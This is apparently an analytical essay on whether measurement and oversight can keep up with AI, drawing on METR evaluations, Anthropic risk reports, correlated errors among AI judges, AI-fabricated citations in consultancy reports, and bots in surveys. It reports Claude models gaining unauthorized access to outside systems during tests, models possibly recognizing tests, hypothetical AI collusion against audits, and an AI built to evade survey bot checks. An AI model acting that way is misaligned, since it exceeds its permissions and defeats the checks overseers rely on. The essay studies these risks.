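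There are 168 primes below 1,000 and only one Carmichael number, so if someone picks a number in that range at random and it passes the Fermat primality test every time, they can be fairly sure it's prime. But suppose they ask a computer to find a number greater than 3 that passes every time and is divisible by 3. The test is as accurate as before, but the search now excludes every prime, so the first number it finds is the Carmichael number, 561.

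ARC worries about an AI system that searches for plans that lead cameras to show smiling people. Some of these plans make people happy, and others tamper with the cameras. If tampering is easier, a thorough search will tend to find it. If no practical method can tell the two kinds of plan apart, questioning the system won't help, because it may not be able to tell them apart either. ARC guesses there is about a 20 percent chance of proving a general result strong enough to rule this out.

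ARC is more hopeful about the near future. It suggests using many overlapping sensors, having AI systems help people find weak points, and investigating anything even slightly odd. It thinks people might manage this way for a long time even in relatively pessimistic cases, perhaps with systems well beyond human ability. Mathematicians did find tests that catch Carmichael numbers, but not until the 1970s.

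### Who thinks of the next sensor?

Christiano's answer to the optimists centres on new ideas like those tests. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems can only build sensors that serve existing metrics, and people are too slow to think of new ones.

During cybersecurity tests, some Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems because a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some relevant records. Staff came across the missing records in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

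Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. One person reading those 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. With AI, Anthropic could answer a question that no human team could have answered by reading. But people had to think of the question, which they did after learning from the earlier incidents what to look for. The gap in the first search was discovered partly because an outside group was going to receive the files.

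METR has also tested fairly directly whether AI systems can think of new measures. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Christiano, but they may soon be out of date, since models have recently gone from poor to excellent on many other tasks. If models learn to propose good measures, people will still have to recognize the good ones, but by Leike's principle that should be easier than proposing them.

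### Measuring AI in 2026

Measuring AI's abilities is a good test of premise 4, because many skilled people work on it and those abilities are changing very fast. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide range to a shortage of sufficiently hard tasks.

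METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Measurement had caught up within the year, but at that rate the horizon grows tenfold every twelve months. Suppose testers pay three people to attempt each of 20 tasks, and each attempt takes 27 hours. The total is 1,620 hours. A year later it would be about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, and each attempt would take at least several weeks.

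A longer horizon also doesn't mean that models can do equally long tasks in an ordinary job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looked at the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, and compared extrapolations from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough, because they compare index-based estimates with messy real work, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers, and cautioned that other abilities might not have sped up as much.

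Measuring whether a model is safe is harder still. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that if developers change their training method and then catch a model lying less often, the model may have become more honest, better at lying, or better at recognizing when someone would catch it. The essay compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked clean while testers caught many of his rivals, because he was better at hiding his drug use.

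In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The value of this AI-assisted measurement depends on whether Claude can be trusted, which is part of what the assessment examines. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

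That last doubt greatly affects how much reassurance a clean test result provides. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a serious hidden problem. If the tests would catch the problem 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If they would catch it only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 8 percent.

The October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR had far more access for two assessments it published in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. From the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most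 of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Checking is also becoming a bottleneck in other sciences. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. A backlog can grow even when testing speeds up. A laboratory that used to think of ten ideas a month and test all ten might now think of twenty and test fifteen. It would learn more than before, but five more ideas would go untested every month. Those ideas do little harm unless people act on them before they are tested.

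### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, checking can keep up with AI. The program Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who trusts Lean's small core doesn't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The optimists have been right about correctness, since AI produces proofs much faster than people used to, and people can also check them much faster.

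However, Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone typed, which can differ from what they meant. In Lean's arithmetic for non-negative whole numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation into Lean can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof, which supports Leike's argument.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that AI companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and colleagues accept that AI can solve major problems, but they regard solved problems as a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

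Proved theorems used to be a good proxy for understanding. A proof had to convince human readers before other mathematicians would accept it, so anyone who wanted credit for a theorem had to explain it. This protected understanding even though nobody measured it, much as firms' need for workers protected people's incomes. A proof checker removes the need for an explanation. So a better measure of one good can weaken the protection of another, even when the measure works perfectly.

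Mathematicians can still choose to understand a proof that a machine has found. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which presents an AI system's refutation of two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. They had simplified the proof and strengthened the result, which would have been hard without understanding the proof. The medallists also gave their warning early, while the field still had plenty of people who knew what understanding a proof was like.

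Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no similar tool can check whether mathematicians understand it. They could be tested on explaining the proof to students or using its main idea on a different problem, but those tests take time and skilled judges. Counting the papers that build on the proof would be quicker, but AI systems can write such papers too, so a high count wouldn't show that mathematicians understand it.

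### Measuring poverty from above

AI has also helped measure local living standards, a good that governments had neglected because they couldn't see it. Many poor countries go years between household surveys, so officials may not know which villages are poorest. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (2016), Jean and colleagues trained a model to predict from daytime satellite pictures how brightly a place would be lit at night, which taught it to pick out features related to wealth. They then used household surveys from five African countries to connect those features to living standards. Their estimates explained up to 75 percent of the differences between places.

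Togo's government used a related method to give cash to poor people during the Covid-19 pandemic. It chose the poorest areas partly from satellite images and then used phone records to choose people within them. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) estimates that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the government's other options, which would have selected people by where they lived. A full register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one.

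This partly confirms Christiano's description, because the new sensor learned from surveys that people had already designed. But the example also shows how much good such a sensor can do, since Togo only needed to apply an existing idea of poverty to people whom no recent survey had reached.

The phone records could become less useful if people learn how the selection works, since some could change their phone habits to look poorer. Regular household surveys would show whether this was happening. A government that stopped its surveys because the AI estimates were cheaper would lose both this check and the data for training the next model.

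### When measurement can keep pace

People can judge the work of AI systems by checking a sample of it. If they check 300 random answers and find no faults, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all answers are faulty, whether there are a million answers or a billion. A growing volume of work is therefore less of a problem than it seems. But to show with the same confidence that a fault occurs less than once in a million answers, they would need to check about 3 million. Random checks also catch only the faults that the checkers can recognize.

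Measurement has the best chance of keeping up with AI where someone can find the true answer in at least some cases, for example from a receipt, a household survey or a staged burglary. The checkers also need to be independent and to have access to the records. How much AI adds beyond that depends on why a particular good is hard to measure.

| Difficulty | What AI can add | What still limits measurement |
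|---|---|---|
| Diffuseness | Cheap analysis of millions of records | Someone has to suspect a loss |
| Counterfactuality | Help with designing and analysing more experiments | Some goods allow no comparison group |
| Delay | Searches of old records for early signs | The signs may not hold for new technology |
| Contestedness | Cheaper ways to ask many people what they value | People still have to choose between values |

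The outlook is therefore good for diffuse losses and poor for contested ones. Delay will remain a problem because AI tutors change quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then by the end of a three-year study of an AI tutor, its successors will be able to handle tasks about a thousand times as long.

Schools could avoid some of this problem by testing pupils instead of the AI tutor. A yearly test of how well children reason without AI would stay useful however often the tutor changed. To measure the effect of AI tutors, though, schools would need results from children who hadn't yet used one, and there are fewer of those children every year.

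## AI-written reports and statistics as evidence

If a ministry tested how well children reason without AI, ministers would learn the results from a report. Ministers, investors and courts rely on surveys, audits and official statistics for facts they don't collect themselves, such as the number of unemployed people or the quality of river water. Governments learn about most of the failures they correct from somebody else's report.

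These documents are never perfect, but people can often trust them because they come from separate sources. A company reports its sales, its auditor looks at the bank statements, and the tax office has its own figures. The company would have to mislead both the auditor and the tax office to hide a bad year. If one AI system ran the company's warehouses, another wrote its accounts and a third audited them, a bad year could go unnoticed. The systems could collude, as a factory and its auditors do in Christiano's 2021 story, or all three could make the same mistake, such as counting returned goods as sales.

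### What a second auditor adds

Two pieces of evidence are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. Suppose two auditors each miss 10 percent of the faults in a company's accounts. If their errors are independent, the second auditor misses a tenth of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1 percent. If they make exactly the same errors, the second auditor finds nothing the first one missed, so together they still miss 10 percent.

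For most pairs of auditors, the misses are partly correlated. Let *r* be this correlation, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Correlation | Faults that pass both auditors | Share of the first auditor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
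| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Auditors who make the same errors can look more reliable than independent ones, because they never disagree. If a set of accounts contains 100 faults and two auditors find the same 90, an estimate based on the overlap between their lists would put the number of missed faults at zero, although they missed ten.

Human auditors share errors too, since many of them had the same training. What matters is whether AI systems share more of them.

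### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agree partly because some wrong answers are chosen more often than others, by people as well as models. But the more accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. Models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often, so buying from a second company doesn't do much to avoid shared errors.

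*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The researchers compared only models from different developers. They also subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common.

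The researchers then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41 percent on a multiple-choice version with known answers. The study can't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

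Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence agreement among AI models provides. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2. At that correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

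All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Using only one model from each company didn't help. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges. Panels of ten people were worth between 4 and 6.

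*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, even between two different kinds of AI judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

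None of this is a reason to prefer worse models. If two better auditors each miss only 2 percent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, about 1.6 percent of faults get past both, compared with 4.6 percent for the weaker pair at a correlation of 0.4. But the second of the better auditors catches only a fifth of the faults the first one missed, so a company that treats their agreement as strong confirmation will be too confident.

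### How much of the record AI writes

AI has quickly come to write a sizable share of some kinds of documents. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied documents up to September 2024. They estimate that AI wrote or substantially changed about 18 percent of the text in American consumers' financial complaints, up to 24 percent in corporate press releases and 14 percent in United Nations press releases. The estimated shares were growing more slowly by then, though perhaps only because newer models' writing was harder to recognize.

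More recent figures for scientific papers are much higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) bases its estimates on words that chatbots overuse. If the trend before ChatGPT had continued, 33 percent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these", but 50 percent did. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least a quarter of abstracts must have had AI help, since (50 − 33)/(100 − 33) is 0.25. Using many such words and the full text of the papers raises the estimate to 89 percent. The method assumes that scientists' own word choices haven't changed, although some may have picked up these words from chatbots. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives 87 percent for astronomy in the first half of 2026.

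These percentages include authors who used AI only to correct the grammar in one section, and a paper with polished English can still contain good data. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI use in 68 percent of short excerpts from discussion sections but only 32 percent of those from methods sections. Use was about twice as high in countries where most people aren't native English speakers, where AI probably removes an unfair disadvantage.

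The evidence on government documents is weaker. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the share of US congressional press releases with a style of dash that chatbots favour rose from about 13 to 25 percent in 2025. The study failed one of its own validation tests, and a punctuation mark can't show who wrote any particular release.

When readers can't tell where AI was involved, it is harder for them to judge whether several reports are independent evidence. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classed about 9 percent of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-written. The researchers read 200 of these articles, and only seven mentioned AI. If five journalists ask similar models to summarize the same company's press release, all five articles may misread its results in the same way, and a reader may think the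 journalists reached the same conclusion independently.

### A report with invented sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses a computer system to automate welfare penalties. In December 2024 it hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system followed the law. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive.

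In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its staff had used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the client's consent, to analyse the system's computer code. At the end of the project, they also asked AI tools to format the draft citations and a list of sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a welfare academic spotted the errors and contacted a journalist. On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of the sources. Deloitte (2025) apologized in October and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded more than A$97,000 of its roughly A$440,000 contract. The department published a corrected version and said that the substance of the review still stood.

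This failure was visible, and correction worked fairly well, partly because a footnote refers to something outside the report. Anyone who knows the field can look for a cited book and find that it doesn't exist. Outsiders can't check the report's main subject, whether thousands of lines of code matched the law, in the same way. There is no sign that Deloitte got this part wrong, but if the AI tool had misread the code, a welfare academic would have had little chance of noticing.

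Outsiders also caught the errors in two similar cases. In June 2026, the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others denied its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In Canada, Deloitte wrote a report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador on the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) found that the report attributed fake studies to real researchers.

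The Canadian case also shows how a correction can lose its independence. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that internal emails showed Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the press investigation. The government relied on the firm to help explain the firm's own mistake, much as the US Army in Vietnam relied on units to count the enemy they had killed.

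### Surveys and the people who answer them

AI also affects surveys, which governments and researchers can use to avoid the problems of written reports. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that answered online surveys coherently and passed the usual checks for inattentive people and bots. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response" (abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

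Westwood showed that AI could pass a survey's checks, but didn't show that this was common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months on a platform that monitors its members. They add that nobody can repeat the test because Westwood didn't release the code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms, but in about 16 percent of those from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders couldn't verify this because Prolific hadn't shared its detector.

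The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific, not statistically different from the in-person rate, to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been careless people rather than AI systems.

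The suspect responses skewed the average. Respondents rated how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 in person. Removing the suspect responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which closed about three quarters of the gap. An AI system built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and each survey paid only $1. That expense offers some protection for now, but the protection will weaken if AI gets cheaper.

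Official surveys have an older problem with falling response rates. The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey, the main source for its unemployment figures, fell from 39 percent in 2019 to 13 percent in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. Britain's statistics office suspended publications based on the survey for several months and later withdrew their status as accredited official statistics. Economics Observatory reports that the response rate for the main American equivalent has fallen from over 90 percent in 2010 to below 70 percent.

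A low response rate does the most harm when it differs between groups. If 5 percent of workers are unemployed, and 10 percent of them answer the survey while 13 percent of those with jobs do, the survey's estimate of unemployment will be about 3.9 percent. Sending it to ten times as many people won't change that. Statisticians can adjust for differences between groups only if they have another source that shows what those differences are.

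*AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (University of Michigan Alumni Association, 2026) describes how some researchers now hope to fill the gap with "synthetic respondents", AI systems that simulate the answers people would give. These could be useful for trying out a questionnaire, but their answers are based on what people have already said or written. If a town's main employer closed last month, the simulated residents might still report having jobs. A match between the simulation and earlier surveys would be weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the AI was probably trained on similar surveys.

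### AI as a checker of records

Optimists can reply that AI also makes errors much easier to catch. Software could look up every footnote in a report like Deloitte's within minutes. In the KPMG case, GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, identified the errors as AI inventions. AI can also compare records nobody has had time to compare. The ONS already checks its survey against the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits and investigates when the two diverge. With AI, an office could do the same for hundreds of pairs of figures.

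AI can also make old records searchable. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) processed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies to see what they disclosed about AI. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a language model to classify passages in American companies' official filings. The number of passages about AI had grown about sixfold, but the number describing actual use had grown only threefold, so the share describing actual use fell from about one in four to one in seven. Investors who judged a company's use of AI by how often it mentioned AI would have been misled.

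This reply is strongest when the AI system compares a claim with a record that it didn't produce, such as a library catalogue or a bank statement. Two models with the same blind spot can still both detect that a book isn't in the catalogue. The reply is weaker when a model has only its own assessment to rely on, such as when it assesses whether an argument is sound. Comparing records would also be less informative than it used to be if AI systems wrote both the company's filings and the press coverage of them.

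### What independence costs

Institutions can keep some of their evidence independent, but most ways of doing so are slower or more expensive than asking another AI system.

| Safeguard | What it provides | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical samples, such as river water or warehouse stock | Evidence that no AI system wrote | Staff have to travel, and some goods, such as trust, leave nothing to collect |
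| Random human audits | An estimate of how often the AI system is wrong | Skilled people's time |
| Separate AI suppliers | Some protection against one company's faults or interests | A second fee, for a small gain in independence |
| Interviews in person | Near certainty that a person answered | Far more per answer than an online survey |
| Running old and new methods together | A direct comparison between them | Paying for both |

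Random audits are probably the most useful check for the time they take. Auditors need to review at most about 400 cases to estimate an error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes a case. To get within 1 point, they need up to 9,600 cases and 2,400 hours. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, a human audit of a sample raised the estimated share of passages about actual use by nearly five percentage points, a big change to a figure of about one in seven. The auditors have to choose the cases at random themselves, because a system that chose its own cases could leave out difficult ones.

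According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), Britain has continued its old labour survey while developing an online-first replacement, so that statisticians can compare the two. Without this overlap, they could not tell a real change in employment from one caused by the new method.

Human checks also lose much of their value if the people doing them ask a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests that many of them used AI, though it doesn't prove it. An auditor with 400 cases to review faces a similar temptation. An audit office could have some of its staff work without AI, but it would have to accept slower work and keep training people to do the job unaided.

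## How long hidden harms took to surface

A serious loss in a country's schools might eventually cause obvious trouble, even if every report about them were wrong. Optimists expect losses of most neglected goods to show up this way, so they reject premise 5 of the argument for drift, that unmeasured losses aren't noticed in time by other means. People did notice the soil damage under Germany's spruce plantations, but only after about a century, which would be far too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

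Cigarettes, leaded gasoline, social media and CFCs (gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans) give a better idea of the usual delay. Four dates matter in each case: when the product came into wide use, when someone first gave a serious warning, when strong evidence of harm appeared, and when a government first took a step after which exposure kept falling. Historians could reasonably place most of these dates several years earlier or later.

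### Cigarettes

Lung cancer was rare before 1900. The rolling machines of the 1880s made cigarettes cheap, and by about 1920 smoking them was common among men in Britain and the United States. The epidemiologists Doll and Hill reported in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) that annual deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947.

The lung cancer epidemic came roughly 25 years after smoking spread, according to *This is not a pipe*. This delay hid the cause, since the typical smoker felt fine for decades. The physician Isaac Adler suggested a link in 1912, but many people thought doctors had just become better at diagnosing the disease. Others blamed car exhaust, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, because men breathed more of it than women did.

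German researchers gave the first serious warning about smoking in 1939, when they compared the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer. A second German study followed in 1943, but because of the war, few English-speaking scientists noticed either. In Britain, Ernest Kennaway also found a statistical link between cigarettes and lung cancer. *Medicine and the Public* explains that this carried little weight because people didn't then regard statistics as a legitimate way to explain a disease.

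Doll (2000), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, recalls that the 1950 study set out to explain the extraordinary rise in lung cancer deaths. The researchers asked hospital patients about their smoking and defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 similar men with other illnesses. Smoking was so common that this comparison depended on very few people, and it would have shown nothing if every man had smoked. But the men with lung cancer were also more likely to have smoked heavily, which made the result more convincing.

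Doll and Hill followed 40,701 British doctors, as *Epidemiological science and cancer control* describes. Studies of this kind found that smoking 35 cigarettes a day made people about 40 times as likely to die of lung cancer. According to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, scientists considered the link proven by 1954.

The next ten years of delay had little to do with measurement. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised to pay for more research. An executive at one company later wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies only had to keep smokers and politicians waiting for the next study, not show that cigarettes were safe. Keeping them waiting was fairly easy because there is always something left to study.

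In 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Cigarette consumption per adult had peaked the year before. Congress then required warnings on packets and banned cigarette advertising from radio and television. Governments later raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking indoors. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and that share did not halve until about 2005.

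The harm from smoking showed up in death certificates, partly because lung cancer had been so rare. Smoking also causes many deaths from heart disease, but heart disease was already common, so a rise in it was much less noticeable.

### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. The fuel went on sale in 1923. In 1924, five workers who made the compound at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed.

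A committee then examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, over a few months. It found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel and saw no good grounds for a ban. It also said harm might take longer to appear and urged the government to continue the research. The government didn't, and for the next forty years industry paid for most of the studies. By the mid-1930s, about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead.

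Robert Kehoe, the scientist who led much of that research, found lead even in people who lived far from traffic and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, realized that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels for natural ones. Patterson had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, and had struggled for years to keep airborne lead out of the samples. In 1965 Patterson calculated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. Since no unpolluted people were left to compare with, Patterson went on to measure the lead in old snow preserved in Greenland's ice.

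Patterson had shown that people carried a lot of lead, but not what it did to them. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study based on baby teeth from more than 2,000 Massachusetts children. They compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. None of the children had symptoms of poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. That group's average was still about 102, slightly above normal, so parents and teachers had no reason to suspect anything. Two psychologists who had worked as experts for the lead industry later accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigators found errors but no misconduct, and a new analysis of the data gave a similar result.

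The harm from leaded gasoline was hard to see because it was spread across so many people. McFarland and co-authors estimated in 2022 that it had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. For people born in the late 1960s, the average loss was nearly 6 points. National IQ figures couldn't have shown this, because test companies regularly reset the scale to keep the average at 100. Raw scores were also rising for other reasons.

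The United States began to reduce lead exposure before Needleman's study appeared. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruined the converters, so these cars needed unleaded gasoline. The Environmental Protection Agency had also ordered refiners to cut the lead in ordinary gasoline to protect health, and a court upheld the order in 1976 without requiring proof of harm. The reduction was therefore partly a lucky side effect of smog control and partly a precaution. Americans' average blood lead fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the conference.

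### CFCs, the fast case

Midgley also developed CFCs, in 1928. They seemed ideal because they weren't flammable or poisonous, and by about 1960 they were in common use. In the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock found traces of them in the air over remote parts of the Atlantic. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland wondered where the gases ended up, and in 1974 they calculated that sunlight would eventually break them apart high in the atmosphere. They predicted that the chlorine this released would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the ozone loss was still mainly a prediction.

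The damage CFCs did to the ozone layer went unnoticed for years because the gases drifted upwards slowly and nobody can see or feel a thinner ozone layer. But British scientists had measured ozone above the Antarctic since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs. In 1985 they reported that the amount there each October had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

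In September 1987, only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and they later tightened this to a ban. They were able to agree quickly for several reasons. Chemists already had theoretical grounds to suspect CFCs, and the British record gave them a baseline. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had resisted regulation but came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes and a treaty would also bind its competitors. Consumers had to give up very little, since a refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold.

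By the early 1980s, most forecasts were for a slow worldwide ozone loss of a few percent. They didn't predict the ozone hole over the Antarctic because they left out chemical reactions on the ice clouds there. People found the hole only because someone had kept measuring ozone.

### Social media

By about 2012 most American teenagers used social media, and their reported rates of depression rose in the following years. The psychologist Jean Twenge gave a prominent warning in 2017. Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent development, replied that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that teenagers who are already depressed may use social media more.

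In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Even a correlation this small can matter when nearly everyone is affected. If half of teenagers are heavy users, 0.4 percent corresponds to a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation between heavy and light users. If the same gap held for depression, and 10 percent of light users were depressed, then about 12.4 percent of heavy users would be. If the technology caused that difference, it would be increasing cases among heavy users by nearly a quarter.

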